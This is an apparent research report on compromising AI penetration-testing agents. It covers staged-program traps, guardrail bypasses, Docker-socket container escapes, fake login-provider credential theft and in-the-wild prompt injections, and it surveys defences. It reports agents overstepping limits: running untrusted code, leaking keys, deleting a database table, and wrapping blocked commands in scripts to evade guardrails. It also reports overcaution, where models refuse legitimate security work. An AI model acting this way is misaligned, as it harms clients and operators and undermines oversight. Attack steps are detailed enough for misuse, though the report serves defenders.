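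The second layer again relies on a label that marks outside content as data, although Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning had just argued that such a label made the attack more credible. They may be right to include it alongside other checks, but the experiment tested all the guardrails together, so it doesn't show whether the label helps, hurts or does nothing.

The paper reports false alarms in fewer than 0.1 per cent of cases but doesn't describe the harmless pages used to measure that rate. The choice of pages matters a lot because a news site will rarely trigger a rule about encoded commands, while a page of hacking tutorials might trigger it constantly, and penetration testers have good reasons to read both. Frequent false alarms would also give users a reason to switch the guardrails off, which they can do with a single setting.

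Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning themselves call the defence fragile. It detects and blocks attacks but does not fix the underlying weakness, and they expect new model capabilities to create new ways to bypass it.

### New routes into CAI

Some hijacks had little to do with the AI model. MITRE's *CVE-2025-67511*, published in December 2025, records a critical flaw in a CAI tool that logs in to other machines. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-302* (2026), the tool made special characters safe in the password but not in the username, machine name or port number. The researcher Edoardo Ottavianelli put fake login details in a hidden comment on a web page, with a shell command inside the username. When CAI found and tried the login details, the command ran on the tester's machine.

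The agent only had to try a password it found on the target, which is standard practice in a penetration test, so the page didn't need to persuade it to run anything suspicious. The damage came from an ordinary programming mistake in CAI versions up to 0.5.9, of a kind that CAI is designed to find. OSV doesn't record whether the guardrails were on during the demonstration, but the published rules mostly cover downloaded pages, saved scripts and web requests, whereas this command went through a login tool.

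A similar mistake in CAI versions up to 0.5.10 let attackers bypass human approval. According to OSV's *Cybersecurity AI vulnerable to command Injection through argument injection*, CAI treated its file search tool as safe and ran it without asking the user. The search program has an option that runs other commands, and CAI passed on whatever options the model supplied. OSV's *CAI find_file Agent Tool has Command Injection Vulnerability Through Argument Injection* describes how an attacker could supply that option by planting text on a web page. An approval step protects the user only if every tool exempt from it is harmless, whatever input it receives.

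Careful programming can fix both mistakes, but it would not have stopped the attack by Pasquini and colleagues in June 2026. They took over the machine running CAI, assuming its optional guardrails were on, with a method that contained no planted instruction for an injection filter to find.

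## Can an AI penetration tester be compromised with no injected instruction?

An attacker who controls the server under test can get an AI penetration tester to run hostile code without giving the model any instruction, by leaving something useful for it to find. Pasquini and colleagues call this agent-phishing in *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team*. Their attacker knew nothing about the tester or its software, and the method worked in 176 of 180 runs.

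This situation is realistic for a security firm examining a suspicious server, or for a military unit whose opponent expects an attack. A company testing its own online shop is less exposed, because the attacker would first have to break into one of its servers or find somewhere to upload files. The experiment used only servers that the attacker controlled completely, so it doesn't show how well one planted file would work on an otherwise legitimate site.

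### A locked file and the program that opens it

One of the three staged servers looked like a developer's machine with a folder left open to the public by mistake. The folder contained:

- several password vaults, encrypted in an unusual format
- pwcrypt, a small program that encrypts and decrypts that format
- a README file explaining that only pwcrypt can open the vaults
- a log from an automated build, in which the master password appeared as if by accident

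An agent ordered to break into the server now has credentials it can't read, the only program that can read them, and a likely password. The obvious next step is to download and run that program, pwcrypt, even though the server contains no instruction to do so.

The other two servers worked the same way. One offered an encrypted configuration bundle with the program that unpacks it, and the other a database backup with the program that restores it. Pasquini and colleagues also built a system of agents that generates such scenes, so an attacker wouldn't need to design each one by hand.

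### Why inspection fails

Before running a stranger's program, the leading models look for signs of malice, such as connections to unknown servers, encoded commands, or attempts to keep running in the background. Pwcrypt has none of these, and it does encrypt and decrypt passwords. But it also has a bug in the code that reads the beginning of a vault.

This kind of error is very common. Suppose a program has room for 100 characters. It checks that new text starts before position 100 and is no longer than 100 characters, but it never checks that the text fits in the space left after its starting position. A 50-character text that starts at position 90 passes both checks and runs 40 characters past the end, into memory that the program uses for something else.

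Honest programmers make this mistake too, so finding it doesn't prove bad intent. The attacker has written one of the vaults to exploit it. When pwcrypt opens that vault, the overflow makes the program run a command stored in the file. An agent that examines the vault sees only unreadable bytes, as it would in any encrypted file.

A trial run doesn't expose the trick either, and it sets off the attack. The command runs as soon as pwcrypt opens the vault, even if the agent only asks for the file's details. The program then prints the correct password and exits normally.

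Lin and Yu's disguised skills relied on a similar confusion between malice and carelessness. Rejecting every program with an exploitable flaw would work here only if the agent found the flaw first. It might, since finding flaws is its job in a penetration test. But these agents were checking whether the program was a trap, and looking for malicious code is a different task from looking for mistakes.

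The database program should have been easier to catch because it ran code stored inside the backup, which the attacker presented as a driver that speeds up the restore. The agents still ran the program in 58 of 60 runs.

### The 180 runs

Pasquini and colleagues tested every combination of ten agents, six models and three staged servers once, for a total of 180 runs. Each run started in fresh containers (isolated environments for running programs), with the agent told to carry out a full penetration test. The run ended when the agent triggered the trap, declared the job finished or reached 70 turns. The planted command only created a marker file, which proved that it had run.

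| Model | Runs in which the planted command ran |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30 of 30 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30 of 30 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30 of 30 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 30 of 30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27 of 30 |
| Total | 176 of 180 (97.8%) |

In all four failures, the model refused to begin the penetration test. Every agent that started work found the program, downloaded it, inspected it and ran it, although its instructions warned that the environment was untrusted. The refusals are not very reassuring, because a legitimate tester can't use an agent that refuses to start.

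The result is strong evidence that these models had no reliable defence against this kind of trap in mid-2026, but the exact percentage is less certain.

The researchers tested copies of the ten products rather than the originals. They put each product's system prompt and main tools into a shared framework, OpenCode, and left out Artemis and nebula because they couldn't copy them faithfully. The ten copies probably resemble each other more than the originals do. The researchers also ran each combination only once, so the experiment can't show how consistently a particular agent and model fall for a particular trap.

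The experiment used only three traps, and, as in the test of CAI's guardrails, the number of different attacks matters more than the number of runs. Three successes out of three are statistically compatible with a success rate as low as 37 per cent, since $0.37^3$ is about 0.05. The true rate is probably much higher, but Pasquini and colleagues concentrated on this type of trap because they had found it particularly reliable.

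The researchers work at Cracken, which sells AI security testing and so has a commercial interest in the weaknesses of free alternatives. They describe their methods in enough detail for others to check, which reduces but doesn't remove this concern. Newer models have also replaced the ones they tested. Pasquini and colleagues accept that better models may recognise such traps, but point out that attackers can use the same models to design better traps.

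### What later tests add

The closest thing to an independent retest came in October with *AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026). It tested eight agents, each with two models and three runs per model, on a web application with a real SQL injection flaw and an added decoy page that no ordinary visitor would open. When an agent kept probing the decoy, the page responded that privileged access required an API key.

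In 9 of the 48 runs (18.8 per cent), the agent took the API key from its own machine and submitted it. All nine were among the 12 runs that used CAI or PentestAgent. In those 12 runs, the less capable of the two DeepSeek models submitted the key every time, and the more capable one half the time. CAI's instructions included checking responses for malicious content, but the key appeared to be just another value that the exploit needed.

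The other agents kept their keys for different reasons. Three ran on Claude models, which recognised an attempt to steal credentials and refused. Strix ran its tools in a sandbox that had no access to the key, so the model could not have leaked it.

Claude Opus 4.8 disclosed no keys in nine runs here, yet it ran the staged program in all 30 of its runs for Pasquini and colleagues. A plausible explanation is that it withheld the key because the request looked like theft, but ran the program because opening a vault with the vault's own program looked like normal work. The comparison is loose, though. Wang and colleagues never ran CAI on a Claude model, or the three Claude agents on a DeepSeek model, so their figures can't separate the model's effect from the agent's.

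A demonstration from late November suggests that suspicion alone doesn't protect an AI penetration tester. In *You Know the Fearsome AI Hacker That’s Terrorizing the World Right Now?*, Landymore (2026) describes how the Danish security firm Baldur turned the hacking agent ARTEX against its own operator. Baldur pointed one of its web addresses at 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses for itself, and ARTEX began preparing an attack on the machine it was running on.

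Baldur then left comments in a page's code that seemed to reveal decryption keys but led to a script that would give the researchers remote control. ARTEX suspected a trap. The researchers responded with a series of error messages that made the script tedious to examine, and ARTEX ran it without examining it. Landymore calls this prompt injection, although the bait is at least as much like a staged find. This is a single demonstration with no success rate, but it suggests that an attacker can discourage careful inspection by making it take more effort, a weakness that a better model may share.

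Developers could also teach agents to recognise honeypots, decoy systems that defenders build to attract attackers. *Rouxii* (2026) describes a penetration tester designed to do this. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tester correctly identified open-source honeypots 97 per cent of the time when its prompt listed their telltale signs, and 19 per cent of the time without the list. The list helps against decoys that others have already studied, but a custom-built server with a few believable files would not match any entry.

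*Say Shibboleth* shows that agents cooperate with staged services even when those services contain no injection. In one test, a server released deployment keys only after the agent had named its model and written a short explanation for each request. The researchers used such answers to pick the correct model out of 15 about 90 per cent of the time. In another experiment, they identified which of four agent programs was connecting in 92 per cent of runs, using signs such as how long the program waited for a slow response.

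The researchers intended this method for defenders who want to know what is attacking them. A hostile target could also use it to identify a legitimate tester's software, then choose an attack suited to that software to break into the tester's machine.

### From the worker to the operator's machine

The planted command normally runs in the worker, the part of the system that carries out commands and interacts with the target. The worker is usually a container on the operator's computer. The orchestrator, which runs the model's decision loop and stores its keys and memory, may run in the same container, in a separate one, or directly on the computer.

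Pasquini and colleagues audited twelve open-source tools to see how far an attacker could get from there. The tools had between 379 and about 26,000 stars on GitHub, a rough measure of popularity. All ran without human supervision, including the audited version of PentestGPT. The researchers turned on every optional sandbox and guardrail. They also assumed that the user had changed all default passwords and would reset the worker after each test, so careless users don't explain the results.

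An attack can pass through five stages:

1. **Worker.** The attacker's code runs where the agent's commands run.
2. **Orchestrator.** The attacker gets from the worker into the software that controls the agent.
3. **Persistence.** The attacker changes something that survives when the user resets the worker.
4. **Escape.** The attacker breaks out of the container.
5. **Operator's machine.** The attacker can run commands on the computer itself.

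Not every attack needs all five. METATRON, nebula and xalgorix had no sandbox, so the first stage already gave the attacker the whole machine.

| What the attacker could achieve | Tools affected, out of 12 | Tools that resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Use the worker to attack anyone | 12 | None |
| Steal secrets | 11 | Strix |
| Keep lasting control by changing code or settings | 10 | Artemis, Strix |
| Gain some access to the operator's machine | 10 | Artemis, Strix |
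| Run any command on the operator's machine | 8 (9 in the summary table) | Artemis, Strix, RedAmon; PentestGPT is unclear |

For the last row, the paper's text gives eight tools, but its summary table marks nine. Eight is better supported. The appendix describes five complete escapes, and together with the three tools that have no sandbox, that makes eight. The extra tool seems to be PentestGPT, which has no entry in the appendix. The paper explains how an attacker could take over PentestGPT's orchestrator, but that orchestrator runs inside the container.

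An attacker could use shared folders as one way out of the worker's container. PentestAgent let its worker write to a settings folder on the operator's machine. If an attacker added an entry there, PentestAgent would run the attacker's command outside the container the next time the operator started the program.

Other tools let the worker reach the orchestrator over the network. AIRecon's orchestrator accepted chat messages from the worker without requiring a login. An attacker could send a message that appeared to come from the user and ask the model to run Python code, which AIRecon ran directly on the operator's machine. Training a model to distrust tool output would not help, because the message arrived with the user's role.

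The most direct route out of the sandbox was the Docker socket. Docker is the most widely used container software, and programs use its socket to start or stop containers. PentAGI and DarkMoon gave their agents' containers access to this socket. An attacker inside one of those containers could start a new one with access to the computer's entire disk, so the sandbox gave almost no protection. PentAGI's published example settings exposed the socket by default.

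Some extra privileges are justified. A network scanner may need to build its own network packets, which an ordinary container isn't allowed to do, and many such tools need administrator rights. But several developers granted far more than the tools required. CAI's production container ran with all of Docker's privileges, and the researchers list four ways to get from that container to full control of the host machine.

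### Stolen secrets and lasting control

The worker doesn't need the operator's secrets, but many tools run it in the same container as the orchestrator. An attacker who compromises the worker could therefore read the API keys immediately.

RedAmon used separate containers but gave both the same internal key. That key gave access to the stored conversations of every user on the installation, including the names of systems they had tested and any passwords they had typed into the chat. If a consultancy ran all its tests from one such installation, a single hostile server could expose what the consultancy knew about its other clients.

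An attacker's changes could also persist after a reset of RedAmon's worker. The worker could write to a folder of program code on the operator's machine, and RedAmon loaded that code each time the worker restarted. From the worker, an attacker could also add a skill to RedAmon's database, and the platform would include the skill's description in every request to the model. This is less certain to work than changing the code, since the model has to follow the text, but resetting or upgrading the containers doesn't remove the skill.

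Strix, the most popular tool in the audit, performed best. The researchers found no reliable way to steal its secrets, stay in the system or reach the operator's machine. Wang and colleagues also found that Strix's isolation protected its key. However, Strix marks tool output with its own text labels, and carefully written output can close the label early and reach the model as if the user had written it.

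### Why the guardrails missed the attacks

Seven of the twelve tools had guardrails to keep the agent from doing harm. Some blocked dangerous commands or allowed only approved programs. PentestAgent and RedAmon checked whether a target was within the scope of the test. CAI looked for prompt injection, and xalgorix decoded hidden text before comparing commands with its list. None of these guardrails prevented an attacker from using the worker freely.

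RedAmon had a list of about 150 sensitive domains, including those of governments and financial institutions, that its agent must never touch. The software compared the target with this list when the user set up a test, and a model later judged each tool call before it ran. Both checks took place in the orchestrator, before a command reached the worker.

An attacker with code running in the worker can contact a government website directly from there, bypassing the orchestrator. The model makes no decision about the request, so the guardrail has nothing to check. The user's screen shows nothing unusual, and the user would notice the request only by searching the worker's raw system logs, which isn't part of normal use.

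The agent could get past the checks even without an attacker. If a tool blocked a command, the agent could write it into a script and run the script, because the guardrail then checked only the request to run a file. Renaming a command or rearranging its arguments often also got past the guardrail.

These guardrails can catch mistakes, such as an undisguised proposal to scan a site outside the agreed scope. They can't contain an attacker, even though CAI and xalgorix included checks that make sense only if their developers expected one. A limit on where the worker can connect has to be enforced on its actual traffic, as in the architecture that Pasquini and colleagues propose.

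### A login page the agent cannot verify

An attacker can also steal an agent's password without getting the agent to run any hostile program. At TROOPERS on June 25, 2026, Vervier described one such attack, which plants references to fake login providers, and argued that it exploits single sign-on, a feature that a penetration tester needs.

After a genuine login, the provider sends the browser back to the shop with a token, a piece of data that confirms who the user is. The shop accepts only tokens from the provider it trusts, which protects the shop from a fake provider, but the user has no similar protection when entering a password. An employee may notice that the login page has an unfamiliar address, but an agent that is new to the application doesn't know the usual address. The fake provider gets the password as soon as the agent enters it, so it doesn't need to produce a valid token.

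In Vervier's example, a company keeps its code in a public GitHub project and runs an AI penetration tester against a test copy of the application before every release. The attacker opens an issue asking for help with the application's "built-in" login provider and gives an address. The agent reads the project's issues for clues, finds the address and tries to log in there with its test account. The talk's outline on the TROOPERS website describes a planned live demonstration in which the agent would give up a user's password, then one of the application's own secrets, then a one-time login code.

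Vervier considers four possible fixes and rejects all of them.

| Fix | Objection |
|---|---|
| Allow only listed providers | Companies run their own providers, which no general list includes |
| Trust a provider only if the application redirects to it | The agent would miss login services that nobody has documented |
| Instruct the model to be careful | The model still has no way to verify a domain |
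| Ask a person to confirm | The test is no longer autonomous |

The third objection is the strongest, because better instructions can't supply a fact that the agent doesn't have. The others describe drawbacks that a team may find acceptable. Most applications use only a few login providers, so a person would rarely have to confirm a new one. An agent could also try an undocumented login service with an invented password. It would learn that the service exists and how it responds to a failed login, without giving a thief anything of value.

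Vervier advises companies to create accounts used only for penetration tests, change their passwords immediately after each test, and search user-written content for planted references. A separate account limits what an attacker can reach with a stolen password. Changing the password afterwards helps less when an agent tests continuously, as in Vervier's example, because the test never ends. A team running such an agent would need to change the password on a schedule.

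### AWS Security Agent

AWS Security Agent, a commercial service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), had the same weaknesses as the open-source tools. It reviews designs and code and runs penetration tests for AWS customers. On March 14, 2026, the researcher Richard Fan published an account of testing the agent itself. AWS made the penetration testing feature generally available on March 31 (AWS, 2026).

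Fan found five vulnerabilities and described four, according to tl;dr sec's *Sandboxing AI Agents, Trivy Compromised, Pentesting AWS' AI Pentester*. AWS had not yet fixed the fifth.

One flaw in AWS's penetration testing agent let a customer aim it at somebody else's website. AWS requires customers to prove that they own a site before the agent tests it, for example by adding a code to the site's records in the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that translates web names into network addresses. According to HackTricks, an online handbook of attack techniques, this check did not prove ownership for applications on a private network because it used the network's own DNS, where the customer can create an entry for any name.

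A customer could therefore list a stranger's domain in the private directory, along with the required code and a harmless internal address. After the check succeeded, the customer could change the entry to the stranger's public address. The service didn't check again, so the agent went on to test a site whose owner hadn't agreed to the test. The model played no part in this mistake, which came from checking only once and relying on a directory that the customer controlled.

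Fan also planted commands in debug messages and gained a remote shell with administrator rights in the agent's sandbox. HackTricks describes one way this can happen. The agent follows a link by passing it to a command shell, and the shell runs part of the link as a command. This is an ordinary injection flaw, like the one in CAI's login tool, and it doesn't require the model to follow an injected instruction.

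Fan used an exposed Docker socket to get from the sandbox to the underlying server and its cloud credentials. Three months later, Pasquini and colleagues reported the same weakness in PentAGI and DarkMoon. Fan's finding makes the Pasquini audit more convincing because Fan worked separately and on a different kind of product.

The agent can also do harm with no attacker present. It sometimes tested for SQL injection with a command that deletes a whole database table, although a harmless query can reveal the same flaw. IANS's *Researcher Manipulates AWS AI Pentester Beyond Authorized Targets* (2026) explains that Fan had built a test application that exposed its users' passwords, and the agent copied them into its reports without hiding them. Anyone who could read such a report could log in as those users.

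Several controls in AWS's current security guidance address these problems, although the guidance doesn't mention Fan or say which controls are new:

- The customer must prove ownership through DNS or the website itself before a test.
- The network blocks requests to addresses outside the approved list.
- AWS monitors attempts to leave that list and stops all of an account's tests if it detects abuse.
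- The agent has instructions to use the least harmful test, such as reading the database's version instead of deleting a table.

The network block is the right kind of control because it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. In Fan's DNS trick, though, the agent was contacting a name on the approved list, so a block that checks only names would let the request through. To stop it, the service would also have to detect that the name now led to a different machine, and the guidance mentions proof of ownership only before a test begins.

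The rule about harmless tests is weaker because it is an instruction the model may not follow. AWS enforces its limits on excessive traffic with fixed rules instead. It also recommends testing only on a copy of the application that customers don't use, which would protect real data if the agent chose a destructive test anyway.

IANS reports Fan's conclusion that website owners can do little to defend themselves against unauthorised AI testing and depend heavily on the vendor's safeguards. Owners do depend on the vendor for the ownership check, which they never see, but they can limit what an agent can exploit, whoever sent it, by fixing the flaws in their sites.

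Software around the agent caused another leak later in the year. Before a code scan, two connecting programs copied the customer's source code to an AWS storage bucket whose name followed a predictable pattern based on the customer's account number. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-87912 and CVE-2026-87913* (2026), published on September 10, the programs didn't check who owned the bucket. An attacker who knew the account number could register the name first and receive the code, including any passwords in it.

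AWS fixed both programs. The update doesn't recover a bucket name that somebody else has already registered, so AWS also recommends that customers check whether the bucket belongs to their own account.

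## Is this happening outside demonstrations?

Attackers have planted instructions for AI on live websites, and criminals have begun to sell tools that generate them. The researchers who found these instructions report no case of one harming a security team. Some of the instructions found on websites come from site owners, who use them to keep AI agents away or to catch intruders.

### Instructions on live websites

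Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for 3,963 typical injection phrases, mostly variations on an order to ignore previous instructions. Many matches came from tutorials and articles about prompt injection, so the researchers checked the matches, partly by hand. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Searches of Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, brought the total to 15,387.

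| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it output nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted text | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the task, with no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

The rows overlap because one injection can have several purposes. For example, a site owner might protect the site's content by telling scrapers to return random numbers. The main targets were scrapers and search engines, and Khodayari and colleagues don't list security scanners among them.

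Site operators wrote about 81 per cent of the injections in the Common Crawl data. Visitors wrote only 220, in places such as comments and forum posts, but these appeared on 81 of the 285 affected hosts. A product review that hijacks a scanner would be one of these visitor-written injections.

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models followed the injected text. They gave 13 models pages containing 100 of the injections and asked for a summary of each page. When the models received only the page's plain text, they followed the injection 3.9 per cent of the time, and the smallest models did so 8 per cent of the time. With the full HTML, the rate was 1.1 per cent. The HTML often shows that a passage is hidden from human visitors, which may make a model less likely to follow it. But some models also failed on long pages, and about a fifth of the HTML runs ended in an error, so the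 lower rate is partly a result of models not answering. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway.

Google searched several Common Crawl snapshots for injections and found mainly pranks, experiments and attempts to promote a business. It found only a few attempts to steal data, all unsophisticated. Malicious injections rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't give the underlying counts, so the increase could be a handful of pages.

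Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026) describes more openly criminal examples. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found the pages through the company's telemetry. The paper details twelve cases, including hidden text that tells an agent to send $5,000 to a PayPal account. Among all Unit 42's detections, the most common aims were to produce irrelevant output (28.6 per cent), destroy data (14.2 per cent) and get past AI content moderation (9.5 per cent). Unit 42 doesn't state how many pages these percentages cover.

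About 38 per cent of the injections were in visible text, often in places few people read, such as the footer. Others were in HTML attributes (19.8 per cent) or in text that the page's styling kept off the screen (16.9 per cent). Khodayari and colleagues classed 87 per cent of theirs as invisible, but the two groups collected pages differently. About half of the injections in the larger study were in HTTP headers, which browsers never display.

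The case most relevant to security assistants is a scam page selling "military glasses", which contained 24 injection attempts meant to make an AI ad reviewer approve it. Like a log reader or code reviewer, an ad reviewer decides whether content is safe. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed success against an ad reviewer in actual use.

### Injection tools for sale

*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for these attacks, based on research from the security company Proofpoint a month earlier. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes advertisements on closed criminal forums for programs that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with planted instructions. Subscriptions start at around $150 a month.

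One tool puts the instructions in a meeting agenda. The invitation appears in the victim's calendar before the victim accepts it, so an assistant that summarises the calendar may read it without the victim doing anything. The instructions are to upload financial data to the attacker and then delete the instructions themselves.

Another tool hides a command inside a PDF. Proofpoint isn't sure an agent would read the command there, so the criminals may be selling a tool that doesn't work. But none of the antivirus engines on the file-checking service VirusTotal flagged the PDF, because it contained no malicious code.

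Proofpoint has not seen attackers use these methods regularly or at scale. It suspects attackers have little reason to change while deceiving people still works so well. The advertised examples target office assistants, but a security team that has an assistant examine suspicious emails would give it the same messages.

### Why the lack of known victims proves little

Khodayari and colleagues, Google, Unit 42 and Proofpoint describe no incident in which planted text harmed a security tool or its users. Guan stole keys from AI code reviewers and Baldur took over the hacking agent ARTEX, but both attacks were research demonstrations.

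This is only weak evidence that real attacks haven't succeeded, because victims may not notice them. Pasquini and colleagues found that the user's screen shows nothing unusual when an attacker takes over an AI penetration tester's worker. An attack on a log reader could leave even less evidence, because a wrongly closed alert looks like any other closed alert.

Companies that notice an attack may not disclose it. Even vendors that paid bounties for Guan's findings had published no advisories when the attacks became public, and a company that has lost its clients' test reports to an attacker has more reason to keep quiet.

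The web surveys' searches for familiar phrases also find mostly direct commands, which rarely worked in the experiments on log readers. They miss false diagnoses, fake login providers and staged programs, which don't need to contain a suspicious phrase. Common Crawl covers few pages behind a login, where scanners do much of their work. Surveys can also miss injections that a site shows only to visitors that look like AI agents.

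A rough calculation shows how easily incidents could stay unknown. If one victim in five notices an attack and one in five of those makes it public, each incident has a 4 per cent chance of becoming known. After 20 independent incidents, there would be a 44 per cent chance ($0.96^{20}$) of no public report. Both fractions are guesses, but they don't seem too pessimistic. After 200 incidents, the chance of no public report would be below 0.1 per cent, so the lack of reports is evidence against a large wave of attacks on security teams.

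### Why defenders plant such text

An AI intruder reads whatever it finds on a site, so a defender can try to stop, delay or detect it with a few planted sentences. Khodayari and colleagues found 598 injections on 18 honeypot hosts. These injections instruct an agent to contact an outside address or do something else that reveals its presence. Google found a site that lures AI readers to a page of endless text, presumably to waste their resources.

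Some traps are much more aggressive. Unit 42 describes a page whose hidden text, apparently aimed at scrapers, contains commands to delete all files and crash the machine. An agent that ran them would do the same damage whether it belonged to a scraper or an authorized tester.

In 2024, Pasquini and other researchers proposed Mantis, an early trap for AI intruders. It sets up decoys, such as a file server that seems badly configured. When an agent connects, the decoy's reply contains a prompt injection meant to take control of the agent's next actions.

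Explicit injections like these now mostly fail, according to the June 2026 audit by Pasquini and colleagues. Their judgement of the older method is more credible because Pasquini worked on both projects, although the team also uses it to introduce a newer method. A patient attacker may still find wording that works, as Guy did with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Traps that rely on false information

In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025) developed 15 techniques against AI intruders. Only one requires prompt injection, and most of the others rely on false information. Their tool, CHeaT, plants the text in places that ordinary users seldom see, such as log files, HTML comments and login banners.

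| What the defender plants | How agents reacted |
|---|---|
| A statement that the machine has no vulnerabilities | Reported that there were none |
| 250 nested folders with enticing names | Consistently followed them to the last one |
| Three files that each point to the next for a password | Went round in circles, then invented files and passwords |
| A password containing special characters that people and models read differently | Often copied it differently from a person, which revealed the AI |
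| A notice that nobody may run penetration tests on the machine | Stopped, citing a lack of permission |
| A message from "IT" with a command that supposedly fixes a flaw | Ran the untrusted command |

The researchers tested three penetration testing agents with four models from 2024. They wrote 249 text traps and put each one in 17 kinds of location, such as a web page or a file name. On average, the traps worked 55 per cent of the time against GPT-4o and 68 per cent against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the other two models in between. For false information, however, "worked" meant only that the agent added it to its notes, so an agent could write down a false version number and still break in.

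A second experiment measured whether the traps stopped an attack. PentestGPT, running on GPT-4o, attacked each of eleven practice machines three times with ten traps in place and three times with none. It never got into a protected machine, which the researchers report as a success rate of 100 per cent. But it got into only seven of the eleven machines without traps, so the traps made a difference on seven at most. Three attempts per machine is also a small number, because PentestGPT got into some of the unprotected machines only once.

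Adding prompt injection to the other techniques generally made them less effective, because the models detected the manipulation. So the decline that Pasquini and colleagues describe had already begun with the models of 2024.

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues also gave the attacking agent ways to resist the traps. A system prompt that described the techniques cut the traps' success rate from 84 to 1 per cent, but the agent also treated 94 per cent of the harmless data as a trap. A majority vote among several detection methods did better overall, wrongly flagging 25 per cent of the harmless data while 14 per cent of the traps succeeded. At that rate, an agent that encountered ten traps would still have a 78 per cent chance of falling for at least one, if each encounter were independent. An authorised tester's agent has the same problem, since it will miss flaws if it rejects a quarter of the genuine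 clues.

Current models may handle many of these traps better, especially the circular files, but the basic approach still seems to work. Horizon3.ai's *Hacking the Hackers* (2026) summarises a study in which Prinos, Brush and Denton collected 10,962 decisions from 21 AI models and compared them with those of 47 human security testers. The company concludes that deception still works on AI attackers, but for different reasons than on people.

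Pasquini and colleagues also used the deception methods from their audit to build a defence. Their open-source system, BlackSea (2026), runs on the defender's machine and targets attacks driven by language models. They don't report a separate success rate for it. The closest evidence is their staged-program experiment, in which almost every agent ran the planted program, but it's uncertain how well that result applies to a working company server.

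### What this means for an authorised tester

A trap meant for intruders can also affect an agent that has the owner's permission. A penetration tester may therefore find hostile text on a client's site even though the client hired the tester in good faith. The client's own security team may have planted the text without telling whoever ordered the test.

The client may not know the text is there. Khodayari and colleagues found 1,018 hosts with almost the same instruction to repeat a fixed string indefinitely. That many copies probably came from shared software or a common template. A visitor or an earlier intruder could also have planted the text, and it may be impossible to tell who did from the wording alone.

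Before the test, testers should ask the client whether the site contains such traps, and they should report any they find without assuming the client set them. The client has a strong interest in answering, because if the agent believes a planted claim that the site has no vulnerabilities, the client pays for a clean report on a site that may still be open to attack.

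## How well do trained models and filters resist injected instructions?

To defend against injected instructions, developers can mark outside text as untrusted, train the model to rank instructions by their source, screen text with a classifier before the model reads it, and check each action the model proposes. All four defenses make familiar attacks less likely to succeed, but each has a particular weakness in security work.

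*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared defences of all four kinds on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The tasks came from AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work such as answering messages, booking travel and making bank payments. The study tested each of five kinds of ready-made injection on 420 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's task. It also included 97 tasks with no attack.

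| Defence | Type | Attacks that succeeded | User's tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| Spotlighting | Marking | 29.1% | 43.3% | 57.7% |
| Sandwiching | Marking | 17.1% | 49.1% | 60.8% |
| DataSentinel | Classifier | 23.4% | 36.1% | 57.7% |
| PromptGuard | Classifier | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |
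| MELON | Action check | 3.9% | 37.7% | 54.6% |
| CaMeL | Planning without the outside text | 1.7% | 37.0% | 57.7% |
| PIPETTE | Training | 0.5% | 57.9% | 64.9% |

PIPETTE is the researchers' own method. In the last column, it beats the undefended model by only three tasks out of 97, so it probably doesn't make the model better at ordinary work.

### Marking untrusted text

Spotlighting puts delimiters around external text to show the model where the data begins and ends. Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the external text, so that the request is the last instruction the model receives.

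Spotlighting barely lowered the success rate of ChatInject, an attack that imitates the markers between messages in a chat, from 46.2 per cent to 45.7 per cent. Sandwiching lowered it to 17.4 per cent.

An assistant that summarises invoices can follow a rule never to act on marked text, but a scanner can't, because every lead it should pursue, such as a form, a version number or a password left in a comment, is in that text. The builder has to let the model use the text as evidence, so an attacker only needs an instruction that looks like evidence. The encoded command that took over CAI worked this way, even though it was inside text labelled as data.

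### Training models to rank instructions

Developers can also train a model to give the builder's and user's instructions priority over anything in tool output. In adversarial training, they plant instructions in simulated tool output and change the model so that it ignores them. One common version uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results. He and colleagues write the basic reward for one run as

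$$r = U(1-A)$$

where $U$ is 1 if the model completed the user's task and $A$ is 1 if it carried out the attacker's. A model that obeys the attacker gets zero, but so does a model that ignores the attacker and then gives up. He and colleagues suspect that this crude signal is one reason why such training can make models worse at ordinary tasks.

Another version trains the model to copy the actions it took when there was no attack. In the worst case, this training reduced the share of attack-free tasks that Llama-8B completed from 40.2 to 15.5 per cent.

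Ranking instructions works when two of them conflict, but an attack on a security agent may not create a conflict. A user who orders a penetration test has already authorised the agent to run exploits, and planted text can offer it an exploit to run. The staged programs that caught almost every AI penetration tester contained no instructions, so the agents had nothing to rank.

A more cautious model can also refuse legitimate work. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 resists prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6. In cyber-related coding tests, it refused malicious requests much more reliably but also refused more of the legitimate ones. The better injection resistance and the additional refusals of legitimate requests may have separate causes, but a security team that upgrades gets both.

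### Screening text with a classifier

A classifier is a separate, usually small model that estimates whether incoming text contains an attack. If the classifier flags the text, the software withholds it from the agent.

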